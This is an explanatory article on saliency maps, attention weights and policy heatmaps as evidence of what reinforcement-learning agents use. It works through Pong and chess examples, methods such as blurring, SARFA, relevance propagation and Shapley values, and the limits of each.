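# Saliency maps, attention maps and policy heatmaps as evidence of what an AI agent uses

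## What the pictures show and what they are asked to prove

Saliency maps, attention maps and policy heatmaps are pictures that researchers use to explain the behaviour of AI agents. An agent here is a trained system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game or steers a robot arm. Many agents run on neural networks, and nobody can tell what a network does by reading its weights, so a picture laid over the game screen is an attractive substitute. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents and sorts them by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or the agent's whole rule for acting. Saliency and attention maps mostly explain single actions, while policy heatmaps explain the whole rule.

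Researchers have often drawn larger conclusions from these pictures than the pictures can support. The Atari game Pong is a good example because several groups have studied agents that play it, and some of them then tested what the pictures suggested.

### One frame of Pong

Pong is table tennis reduced to a ball and two paddles that slide up and down. A player scores a point when the opponent misses, and the first to 21 wins. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues trained an agent to play it in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). One frame they published shows the ball travelling towards the agent's paddle, on the right of the screen, while the agent moves the paddle into place to return it.

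The agent's observation at that moment is a greyscale version of the frame, cropped and shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels. A stack of layers that detect local visual patterns processes it first. A recurrent layer of 256 units, which carries information over from earlier frames, comes next, and the last layer puts out one number for each available action plus one extra number. The numbers for the actions are the logits, the network's raw scores before anything turns them into probabilities. A standard function called softmax does the turning. If $z_a$ is the logit for action $a$, the probability of that action is

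$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

so that logits of 2, 1 and 0 for up, stay and down (invented numbers) would give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The policy is the agent's rule for getting from what it observes to those probabilities. The extra number is the value estimate, the agent's prediction of the reward still to come from the present state.

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by playing, without being told the right move for each frame. It receives reward when someone scores, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions more likely if they were followed by more reward than predicted, and less likely if they were followed by less. The reward to come is usually a discounted sum, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, and Greydanus and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99. Their method trains the policy (the "actor")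 and the value estimate (the "critic") together in one network. After 40 million frames, the agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time. The researchers also saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training and drew maps for each to see how the maps changed.

### Three pictures of that frame

A saliency map scores each part of an input by its estimated influence on a chosen output of the network. Greydanus and colleagues made maps for the policy by blurring one small patch of the frame at a time and measuring how much the logits changed. In the Pong frame, almost all the saliency is on the agent's own paddle, and the ball is not highlighted. Once the agent has hit a shot that the opponent cannot reach, the saliency is entirely on the ball. The group also made maps for the value estimate and found that the brightest regions were generally in very different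 places. A frame therefore has no single saliency map, and a caption that doesn't name the output is incomplete.

This agent has no attention map because its network contains no attention. An attention weight is a number that sets how much one position in a network draws from another, and only networks designed with attention compute it. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, built attention into Atari agents and plotted the weights as a map of what matters for the current decision. For the Pong frame, such a map would be a grid of lighter and darker cells, lightest where the network drew most heavily at that step. The researcher changes nothing to obtain it, since an ordinary pass through the network already computes the weights. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement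 Learning*, use the term "attention profile" differently, for saliency added up over each object on the screen.

A policy heatmap covers many states at once and shows what the policy would do in each, or where it would lead. The published frame is just one cell of it. For Pong, a researcher could plot the ball's height on the horizontal axis and the height of the agent's paddle on the vertical axis, set the game to every combination, and colour each cell by the probability of moving up. A competent player should produce a diagonal border, with "up" wherever the ball is higher than the paddle. But the map also depends on where the researcher puts the opponent's paddle. If it is always level with the ball, as it mostly is in ordinary play, an agent that follows the ball and an agent that follows the opponent's paddle produce the same diagonal. Holding the opponent's paddle at one height makes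 the second agent's border horizontal, because the ball's height no longer affects its moves.

### Four claims of rising strength

People use pictures like these to support claims that differ a good deal in strength.

| Claim | Example from Pong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The output is sensitive to these pixels | Blurring the paddle moves the logits | Alter the pixels, leave the rest alone, measure the output |
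| The behaviour relies on this object | Without sight of the opponent's paddle the agent misses the ball | Change the object in the game, let the agent play on, compare results |
| The agent represents a concept and acts on it | The agent works out where the ball will arrive and goes there | Vary the concept separately from whatever usually accompanies it; alter the internal signal that supposedly carries it |
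| This is the agent's strategy or goal | The agent plays a fixed routine that beats this one opponent | Whole games in situations where rival strategies or goals lead to different behaviour |

Every row calls for an intervention, a deliberate change to the input, the game state or the network to see what follows. The rows differ in where the researcher makes the change and where they measure its effect. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, draw the process as a causal chain in which the game state produces pixels, the network turns pixels into logits, the logits select an action, and many actions in a row make up behaviour. Saliency methods change the pixels and measure the effect on the logits. This tests only the link from pixels to logits, while a claim about reliance or strategy has to cover the whole chain from game state to behaviour. Pong also never draws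 a blurred ball, so the network's response to one may have little to do with its response to anything that happens in play.

So a saliency map can support the first claim, but only under certain conditions. A change in the logits need not change the action. For example, adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but a map computed on logits would still register the change. An attention map doesn't support the first claim until someone alters the attention weights or the input and measures the output. The policy heatmap does show how the policy varies with the parts of the game state its maker varied, rather than with pixels. But if several objects moved together, it doesn't show which of them made the difference.

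Greydanus and colleagues drew much stronger conclusions about their Pong agent than their map supported. They reasoned that because the ball and the opponent move deterministically, the agent needs little from each frame and so has learned a precise series of winning actions. They took this as evidence that it "is not robust and has overfit to the particular opponent". Atrey and colleagues, who collected published claims of this sort, list four about this agent and found no experiment behind any of them. The dark ball in the map has at least one other possible explanation. The blur changed only the current frame, and the agent had already received the ball's position in all the earlier ones, so an agent that tracked the ball closely through its memory could have produced the same dark patch.

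Later groups did run experiments, on other Pong agents. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, obtained maps that highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope from a sensible player. When they made the opponent's paddle invisible but left the opponent in the game, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height, and the agents had come to depend on it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, take this as proof that such maps show which parts of the input are decisive but do not explain the reasoning.

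Two further results make it less likely that an agent fails on a screen with a missing paddle only because the screen is unfamiliar. Blüml and colleagues report that performance also drops when the opponent stays visible but behaves differently, for instance by standing still while the ball approaches the agent. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents that choose their moves based on a list of objects, with the opponent removed from the list. These agents played both the normal game and the version with the hidden opponent, so the altered game was still playable.

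*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues call previously unknown. It describes a Pong agent trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball. Against a person, or an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time, the agent did no better than random moves. In hindsight, the 2017 verdict of overfitting to the opponent seems fairly sound. But the map did not establish it, and the later experiments point to a mechanism other than a memorised series of actions. Those experiments also concern different agents, so they prove nothing about the original one.

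Sensitivity and reliance can also agree. Beylier and colleagues compared agents in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents trained with two of their four algorithms had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, and their scores collapsed when the researchers changed the bricks' colour. Agents trained with the other two had about 20% there and played on as before. The maps were a good guide to reliance here, but the researchers needed the recolouring test to find that out. Beylier and colleagues concede that such profiles cannot establish on their own whether the policy uses a feature.

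Atrey and colleagues give a template for the third claim, in which a set of objects X is salient, so the agent has learned a representation R, which results in behaviour B. A map can show X and a recording of the game can show B, but R is a guess about what connects them, and usually several guesses fit. For example, the agent might compute where the ball will land, or it might read the ball's height off the opponent's paddle. Either explanation can fit the same bright objects on the map and the same successful returns.

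Goals are even harder to identify, because two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training. Delfosse and colleagues cite the platform game CoinRun, in which the coin the agent was meant to reach was always at the end of the level during training. When other researchers moved the coin, the agents avoided it and still headed for the end of the level. A map highlighting the coin in a training frame would have been consistent with either goal, reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level.

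### Why agents are harder to read than image classifiers

Saliency maps for agents come from image classification, where the task ends once the model has labelled the photograph. In Pong, the reward for an action comes much later. Delfosse and colleagues put the average time from the start of a point to its reward at 60 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a point 60 steps away counts for about 0.55 of an immediate one. A map describes only one step. A region with a faint effect at each of those 60 steps may decide the point, while a bright one may be shifting the logits at a step when any move would do.

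A map over the current frame also cannot show what the agent uses from memory. Greydanus and colleagues tried to test this separately by shrinking the agent's memory vector by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. The change was largest just before the ball met the paddle, though they rightly cautioned that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that instant.

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, whereas a classifier gets the same test photographs whatever labels it assigns. If an agent moves its paddle differently at step 10, it may be in a different game state by step 50, so maps from step 50 of an altered and an unaltered run may show two different situations. For the same reason, maps taken from ordinary play cover only the states that the policy reaches.

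Finally, objects in a game move together. In 100,000 frames of random play, sampled every tenth frame, Delfosse and colleagues measured a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. Photographs also contain regularities (cows tend to stand on grass), but here the opponent's program creates the link, so watching more ordinary play will hardly separate the two. The correlation can also distort the map. If two objects carry the same information, a network may use one when the researcher blurs the other, so both appear dim on the map even though the agent needs at least one of them.

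An agent that gathers its own experience in this way can go wrong in training without any sign in its score. It overfits when its success in training depends on features that don't hold elsewhere, as when a Pong agent can beat only the opponent it trained against. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when later training makes an agent lose an earlier ability, and a researcher can detect it by finding an old checkpoint that can still do something the newest one can't.

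## Computing a saliency map for an agent

To make most saliency maps for agents, a researcher runs the trained network on a frame and records an output, then alters a small part of the frame, runs the network again and scores that part by how much the output changed. Repeating this across the frame gives a grid of scores, which the researcher enlarges to the size of the screen and overlays on the game as colour. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and the game doesn't advance. A few methods replace the repeated runs with a calculation inside the network, but they also produce one score per pixel or object.

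The loop does not specify which output to record, how to alter the frame, or which frames to use. Two researchers who choose differently can get quite different maps of the same agent without either making a mistake.

### Output, alteration and frames

For the Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues, a map can score changes in all the logits together, in the chosen action's logit alone, or in the value estimate. Many other Atari agents are deep Q-networks, which have no separate policy output. They compute an action value $Q(s,a)$ for each action, which is the discounted reward they predict if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then plays on as usual. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value. An action value mixes two quantities:

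$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \text{Adv}(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of the state, and the advantage, Adv, is how much better or worse the action is than what the agent usually does in that state. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on agents of this kind and complained that people who draw the maps often ignore that $Q$ combines the two. A map of $Q$ can highlight an object that lowers the value of the state even if the object has no bearing on which action is best.

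An ideal alteration would remove information and add none. Greydanus and colleagues blurred the frame instead of using a plain grey square, as earlier work on photographs had done, because a square adds its own colour and edges and might, for example, make a classifier more confident that a photograph contains an elephant. But blurring hasn't solved the problem. Huber and colleagues tested maps by hiding whole frames and uncovering the most salient pixels first. Maps made with black patches did well only when the frame was also hidden with black, while maps made with grey patches or blur did better when it was hidden with random noise. A map therefore shows sensitivity to one kind of alteration, and the researcher has to decide whether that kind is meaningful in the game. This is easier in board games, where the researcher can take a piece off the board. Removing a piece may change the legal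 moves, though, so a fair comparison has to use only moves that are legal both with and without it.

Greydanus and colleagues watched three games of 2,000 frames each and noted what stood out, a method that leaves a lot of room for picking frames that suit a story. Huber and colleagues selected their example frames with an algorithm that looks for important states that differ from each other. Beylier and colleagues used the same 50 frames for every checkpoint, so that any change in the result had to come from the network's weights. They required each frame to contain every object under study, with no two overlapping, so that they could assign each pixel to an object.

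The colour scale also affects how a saliency map looks. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) found that the highlights flashed when they scaled the colours separately for each frame and changed more smoothly when they used one scale for the whole video. With separate scales, some region of every frame appears at full brightness, even when nothing on the screen affects the agent's output much.

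### Gradients

The oldest approach needs no altered frames at all. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, set it out for a deep Q-network. Close to a given frame $s_0$, the action value behaves roughly like a linear function of the pixels, $Q(s,a) \approx w^\top s + b$, and the slopes are the derivatives

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

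Each pixel's score is its slope, usually without the sign. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and one of them has a slope of 0.3, brightening it by 0.01 raises the action value by about 0.003. With several outputs, the slopes form a table with a row for each output and a column for each pixel. This table is the Jacobian, hence the name "Jacobian saliency". The network computes all the slopes for one output in a single backward pass, the same operation that training uses to adjust the weights, so a gradient map takes very little compute.

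The slopes in a gradient saliency map hold only for tiny changes to the input. Deleting the ball from a Pong frame is a large change, and an output that barely responds to tiny changes in the current frame can still drop sharply when the ball is gone. Greydanus and colleagues add that the combination of pixel changes that moves an output fastest may not resemble anything in the game. They found the resulting maps hard to read, and so did Rosynski and colleagues, whose maps mixed noise with the important features for every agent they tried.

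Several variants produce cleaner maps. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Grad-CAM uses an inner layer of the network, where each type of unit produces a small map of where it detected its pattern. It weights each map by the gradient averaged over that map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part. Rosynski and colleagues preferred guided backpropagation because its maps were the most stable from frame to frame, although randomisation tests on image classifiers had already raised the suspicion that it mostly traces edges.

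### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues start by making a blurred copy $\tilde I_t$ of the current frame $I_t$, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. They then mix the copy into the original around one location $(i,j)$:

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + \tilde I_t \odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M$ is a smooth round bump centred on $(i,j)$ with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 pixels). Where the mask is 0.5, the result is half original and half blurred, and far from the centre the frame hardly changes. Blurring a ball near $(i,j)$ gives the network less precise information about its position.

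If $\ell$ stands for the logits from the original sequence of frames and $\ell'$ for the logits after the blur, the score of the location is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \ell - \ell' \rVert^2$$

that is, half the sum of the squared changes. The map for the value estimate uses $\tfrac{1}{2}(V - V')^2$ in the same way. Greydanus and colleagues computed scores only at every fifth pixel in each direction, which for an 80 by 80 frame means 16 × 16 = 256 altered frames. Together with the unaltered frame that is 257 forward passes, and since one network puts out both the logits and the value estimate, the same passes give both maps.

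They measured logits rather than probabilities because the maps came out sharper. The drawback is that a region can score highly without affecting the agent's behavior. In the Pong example, the invented logits were 2, 1 and 0 for up, stay and down. Suppose blurring region A turns them into 3, 2 and 1. Each has moved by 1, so the score is ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5. But an equal shift in all the logits changes no probability, so the agent still moves up with probability 66.5%. Now suppose blurring region B turns the original logits into 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The score is ½(0.25 + 0.25 + 0) = 0.25, a sixth of A's, yet the probability of moving up falls to 45.0%, equal to that of staying. The finished map would show A as bright and B as faint, although only blurring B changes the probabilities of the agent's actions.

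The same shift would be meaningful for a deep Q-network, because if all three action values rise by 1, the network predicts one more unit of reward whatever the agent does next. So the 1.5 is quite reasonable as a description of value, although it is misleading about a policy.

### Masking whole objects

Patches rarely line up with objects. Iyer and colleagues therefore find the objects first, by sliding a small picture of each type (a ghost, a cherry) across the screen until it matches. They paint one object over with the background colour to get an altered state $s_o$, and score the object by

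$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $a$ is the action the agent chose. Unlike the blur score, this one keeps its sign. A positive $w$ marks what they call a "good" object, one whose presence raises the predicted reward. A negative $w$ marks a "bad" one, since the action value improves once the object is gone. For someone watching Ms. Pac-Man, that is a good deal more useful than a glow that treats ghosts and cherries alike.

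Scoring $k$ objects reportedly takes $2k$ forward passes, but the unaltered frame needs only one pass, so $k+1$ are enough. Preparing the list of objects is the bigger difficulty, because anything the researcher leaves off gets no saliency score. If the list omits the score display or the pattern of eaten dots, an agent that uses either will appear to use something else.

Because $w$ measures an action value, it is also affected by objects that matter to every action alike. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing White, moves its bishop to b6 and traps the black queen and a rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it ruins White's prospects after any move, so both object masking and the method of Greydanus and colleagues highlight it.

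### SARFA

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to leave such pieces out. It works with any way of altering the input and changes only how the researcher turns the outputs into a score. They define it on action values, but it works the same way on logits.

Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original state and $s'$ the altered one. The first ingredient is specificity, the drop in the chosen action's softmax probability:

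$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

An alteration that moves all outputs equally gives $\Delta p = 0$. To measure relevance, Puri and colleagues set the chosen action aside, apply softmax to the remaining actions only, and compare the results before and after with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

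If the alteration leaves the other actions in the same proportions, $K$ is 1, and it falls towards 0 as they get reshuffled. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ingredients, which is low whenever either of them is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

(An appendix by Huber and colleagues prints the divergence itself in place of $K$. That would turn the penalty into a bonus, so anyone implementing SARFA should work from the original formula.)

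Region A has $\Delta p = 0$, so it scores 0. For region B, $\Delta p$ is 0.665 − 0.450 = 0.215. Among the remaining two actions, the share of "stay" rises from 73.1% to 81.8% and that of "down" falls from 26.9% to 18.2%, so $D_{KL}$ is about 0.021 and $K$ about 0.980. The score is 2 × 0.980 × 0.215 / (0.980 + 0.215), or about 0.35. SARFA ranks the two regions in the opposite order from the blur score.

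Another hypothetical region, C, illustrates the effect of the relevance term. Altering C raises the logit for down from 0 to 3 and does not change the logits for up and stay.

| Region altered | Logits after | Probability of "up" after | Blur score | Chosen output, before minus after | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 1 | 66.5% | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 45.0% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
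| C | 2, 1, 3 | 24.5% | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

Object masking measures the difference in the chosen output, which is zero for C even though the agent would now most likely move down. SARFA penalises C with a $K$ of 0.55, but C still scores highest because the drop in probability is so large. Without the penalty, C would have scored 0.59.

Puri and colleagues regard features like C as irrelevant to the chosen action. Their example is a black pawn in the same chess position. Removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive but doesn't affect the move Stockfish played. Calling such features irrelevant is debatable, because C fully explains why the agent moves up rather than down. Without C, "down" is the better move. Puri and colleagues chose the harmonic mean over the plain average, the geometric mean and the minimum because it agreed best with the pieces that strong players had marked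 as important in 100 chess puzzles. Huber and colleagues point out that this tests agreement with human reasoning, and the program may reason differently.

Applying SARFA to action values also makes its scores depend on the scale of the game's rewards, because softmax depends on the scale of its inputs. If every reward were ten times larger, the action values 2, 1 and 0 would become 20, 10 and 0. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action would play exactly as before, but region B's score would rise from 0.35 to 0.67. SARFA scores are therefore not comparable between games, or between agents trained on differently scaled rewards.

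### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from an output and passes its value back through the network, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the input. In its simplest form, a unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ shares it out among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. If a unit with relevance 2 receives contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 1.5 and 0.5. Ignoring bias terms, the total relevance is the same in every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output the researcher started from. Practical versions modify the rule, partly to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

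Beylier and colleagues use this method for most of their work on Atari agents because it gives sharper maps than gradients and needs far fewer runs than altering patches. They first trace the output back to the last hidden layer and keep the units that together account for 90% of the relevance. They then trace each of those units back to the pixels, add up the results over each object and average over their 50 frames. A large object can have a high total just because it has many pixels, so they compare agents on the same frames rather than drawing strong conclusions from one agent's totals. They also repeated their main results with gradients and altered patches, a sensible check because nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

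The method divides up the network's actual output. It does not compute what the output would have been without the ball, so even a first claim that the output is sensitive to the ball needs a test with an altered frame. The simple rule also gives no relevance to a pixel with value 0, whatever the weights are, so a black object on a bright background would not show up on the map. If the researcher starts from a single logit, the map includes the part that all logits share, which does not affect the policy. This is the same problem as with region A. Starting from the difference between the chosen logit and the runner-up avoids it, both here and for gradients.

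### Shapley values

Every method that alters one region at a time has trouble with duplicated information. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives this as its main objection to such maps, since each alteration tests one local feature and doesn't measure joint effects. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, deal with this by considering every combination of features.

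The idea is to hide all the features of a state, reveal them one by one in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ appears. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. Written over subsets $C$ of the full set of features $F$, with $v(C)$ for the output when only the features in $C$ are known, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F| - |C| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

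Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply Shapley values to agents. In their running example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where a sign gives the direction and distance of its destination, "right" and "10 miles", and the car turns right. Suppose that either item is enough for the car to turn right, and that without both it picks a side at random. Hiding either one alone changes nothing, so a map made by hiding one item at a time scores both at zero. In the Shapley calculation, the first item revealed raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 when averaged over both orders. If the car used only the direction, the direction would get 0.5 and the distance 0.

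The result depends heavily on how one fills in the features treated as unknown, because a trained network needs a complete input. Beechey and colleagues average the policy over the states that the agent visits and that share the known features. This excludes impossible situations, but it can credit a feature the network never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues found the ball and the opponent's paddle almost perfectly correlated, so the paddle would get credit even in an agent that didn't use it. A second method fills in the unknown features from other states, whether or not they fit the known ones. A feature the network doesn't use then gets exactly zero credit, but the network has to process frames that never occur, such as one with the ball at the top and the opponent's paddle at the bottom. The second method seems better for finding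 out what a network uses, despite the unrealistic frames, though Beechey and colleagues prefer the first.

Their most useful contribution is probably to separate the agent's behaviour, its outcomes and predictions of its outcomes. At the first junction, both roads lead to the destination in the same number of steps. Each action has a reward of −1 and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 either way. The direction on the sign therefore decides the turn but doesn't affect the return. At the next junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected return there is 9 with the sign and 4 without it, so for a car that uses only the direction, the direction's outcome score is the full difference of 5. Maps of logits can't distinguish an effect on behaviour from an effect on the return. However, the outcome version hides a feature only in the state being explained. A Pong agent that lost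 sight of the ball for a single frame might well recover, so a low outcome score in that frame doesn't show that the agent can do without the ball.

Computing Shapley values exactly becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets. Ten objects have 1,024 subsets, but the 256 patches of a blur map have about 10⁷⁷. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train two networks to approximate the values instead. One learns to predict the agent's output from partly hidden states, and the other learns to output the Shapley values of all features at once. Their proof that the results are exact covers only states that the agent's policy visits, and it assumes that the networks are flexible enough and that training finds the best possible solution. In practice the values are estimates from a neural network,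 which also needs checking.

Zuo and colleagues also train a network to draw the maps, but without Shapley values. Their system, VisionMask, produces a separate map for each action. Training rewards it when the highlighted pixels alone lead the agent to that action, when the remaining pixels leave the agent undecided between all actions, and when the highlighted area is small. Comparing the maps for "down" and "up" helps with questions like the one about region C. But frames with most of the picture filled in are unusual inputs for the agent, and Zuo and colleagues found that the choice of filling mattered here too, with the game's background working best.

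### Why policy and value maps of one frame differ

The policy and value maps can differ even when the logits and the value estimate come from the same recurrent layer, as they do in the agents of Greydanus and colleagues. If blurring a patch changes the layer's activity by $\Delta h$, the logits change by $W\Delta h$ and the value estimate by $u \cdot \Delta h$, where $W$ and $u$ are separate sets of weights. When $W\Delta h$ is large and $u \cdot \Delta h$ is close to zero, the patch is bright on the policy map and dark on the value map. The reverse can also happen. The two maps also have different units, so their brightness can't be meaningfully compared.

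To play well, an agent may need different information for its policy than for its value estimate. The score display in an Atari game is useful for judging how the game is going but almost useless for deciding whether to go left or right. Huber and colleagues found that none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the score display, while all the other methods they tested regularly did. In Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues saw an alien light up on the policy map when the agent seemed to start aiming at it, then on the value map shortly before the shot earned its points.

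Mapping the outputs separately can also help find programming errors. Rosynski and colleagues built an agent whose network computed the state value and the advantages in two separate streams. It scored over 3,000 points in the game Seaquest, about as much as a comparable network, and nothing seemed wrong. When they mapped each stream, the gradients for the value stream were strong but chaotic. This led them to check the code, where they found a wrongly connected layer and a faulty merging of the streams.

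### Memory and things that are not in the frame

A blur score measures only the information that the current frame adds to the agent's memory, so the dark ball in the Pong map was ambiguous.

Deep Q-networks have a version of the same problem, since they usually receive several recent frames at once. Iyer and colleagues' agents received four, so if a researcher paints over a ghost in only the newest frame, the other three still show it.

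In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure the role of memory directly by shrinking the agent's memory vector by 1%. They shrank the vector because its numbers have no spatial layout and so can't be blurred. Making them all slightly smaller reduces the weight of the past relative to the current frame. The effect peaked just before the ball met the paddle in both Pong and Breakout, but Space Invaders showed no clear pattern. The agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at those moments. It would have helped to include a control that shrank the signal from the current frame by 1% and checked whether the effect peaked at the same times. Even if one accepts the peaks, the test gives only one number per frame, so it shows when memory matters but not what the memory contains.

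One could also alter an object in all of the last $m$ frames and rerun the network on them. With 256 patches and 20 frames, a single map takes 5,120 passes. The map would account for the agent's recent memory, but the recorded frames would still show the moves the agent made with a clear view of the ball.

Blurring or masking can only remove things from a frame, so a saliency map made this way can miss the effect of something's absence, however many passes are run. If Ms. Pac-Man turns into a corridor because it contains no ghost, blurring the empty corridor leaves it empty, so the outputs hardly change and the corridor stays dark on the map. Someone would have to add a ghost to test whether its absence mattered. A gradient does give scores to empty pixels, but it measures the effect of brightening each one slightly, which is very different from adding a ghost. Saliency maps also miss facts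 that never appear on the screen, such as the opponent's habit of following the ball. The hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues planted were much easier for a map to detect because they were visible in every frame.

### Which method for which question

| Question | Method | Cost for one frame |
|---|---|---|
| Which pixels would move an output if they were slightly brighter or darker? | Gradient | One forward and one backward pass |
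| Where does a loss of detail disturb the policy or the value estimate? | Local blurring | 257 forward passes (80 × 80 frame, every fifth pixel) |
| Does this object raise or lower the predicted reward? | Object masking | $k+1$ forward passes for $k$ objects |
| What favours this action over the others? | SARFA | Same as the alteration it uses: 257 for blurred patches, at most 33 for the pieces on a chessboard |
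| How does one output divide up over the pixels or objects? | Layer-wise relevance propagation | One forward pass and one sweep back for a plain map |
| How should features that carry the same information share the credit? | Shapley values | $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features, each averaged over many states; a single pass once someone has trained a network to estimate them |

Huber and colleagues timed several methods on a single graphics card. Making a map with black patches took 11 seconds with one-pixel patches and 2.8 seconds with two-by-two patches. Blurring took 5.8 seconds with circles of radius 2 and 0.3 seconds with circles of radius 10. RISE, which covers the frame with thousands of random masks and averages the results, took about 5 seconds for 3,000 masks. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many partly deleted frames, took up to 34 seconds. Newer hardware will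 have shortened these times. Researchers can also run the altered frames in batches, because the frames don't depend on one another.

For a single frame, computation is rarely a reason to settle for a gradient, but it becomes one for long recordings or many checkpoints. A blur map of every frame in a 2,000-frame game takes 514,000 forward passes, and repeating that for 20 checkpoints takes over ten million. Coarser patches or a small fixed set of frames, as Beylier and colleagues used, reduce this number. Whichever score the map shows, the forward passes on altered frames already give the action probabilities, so reporting them next to the map takes no extra computation and would immediately reveal a region like A.

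## Reading attention weights

An attention map takes even less computation than a gradient map, and it accurately records the attention weights that one checkpoint computed for one input (further training can shift them). It is much harder to tell from these weights what the agent uses.

### From queries to a weighted sum

Attention operates on a list of positions, each holding a vector of numbers. The positions may be cells of a grid laid over the screen, past observations, squares of a chessboard or words of an instruction. For every position $j$, the network computes a key $k_j$, which serves for matching, and a value vector $v_j$, which holds the content to pass on. (It has nothing to do with the value estimate.) The part of the network that gathers information supplies a query $q$. The network compares the query with each key by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up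 the products. Softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights $A_j$, which add up to 1, and the output $o$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$A_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o = \sum_j A_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stabilises training, as Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*.

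Suppose a Pong agent compares one query with two positions, the ball and the score display, and gets scaled scores of 2.2 and 0. Since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9 and $e^0$ is 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and on the map the ball is nine times as bright as the score display.

Most networks compute several sets of attention weights in parallel, one for each attention head, and each head has its own query, key and value matrices. The layer joins the outputs of its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by another learned matrix. A transformer stacks several such layers, each followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The agent in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Esslinger, Platt and Amato, 2022) has two layers of eight heads and a memory of 50 observations. It therefore computes 16 attention maps of up to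 50 by 50 weights for each decision, and researchers have to choose which of them to print.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

In the Pong example, suppose the ball's value vector has length 0.1 and the score display's has length 5. The ball then adds a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the output, and the score display adds one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The score display contributes more than five times as much as the ball, even though it is dimmer on the attention map. If all positions had the same value vector, the weights would make no difference, because any weights that add up to 1 would give the same sum.

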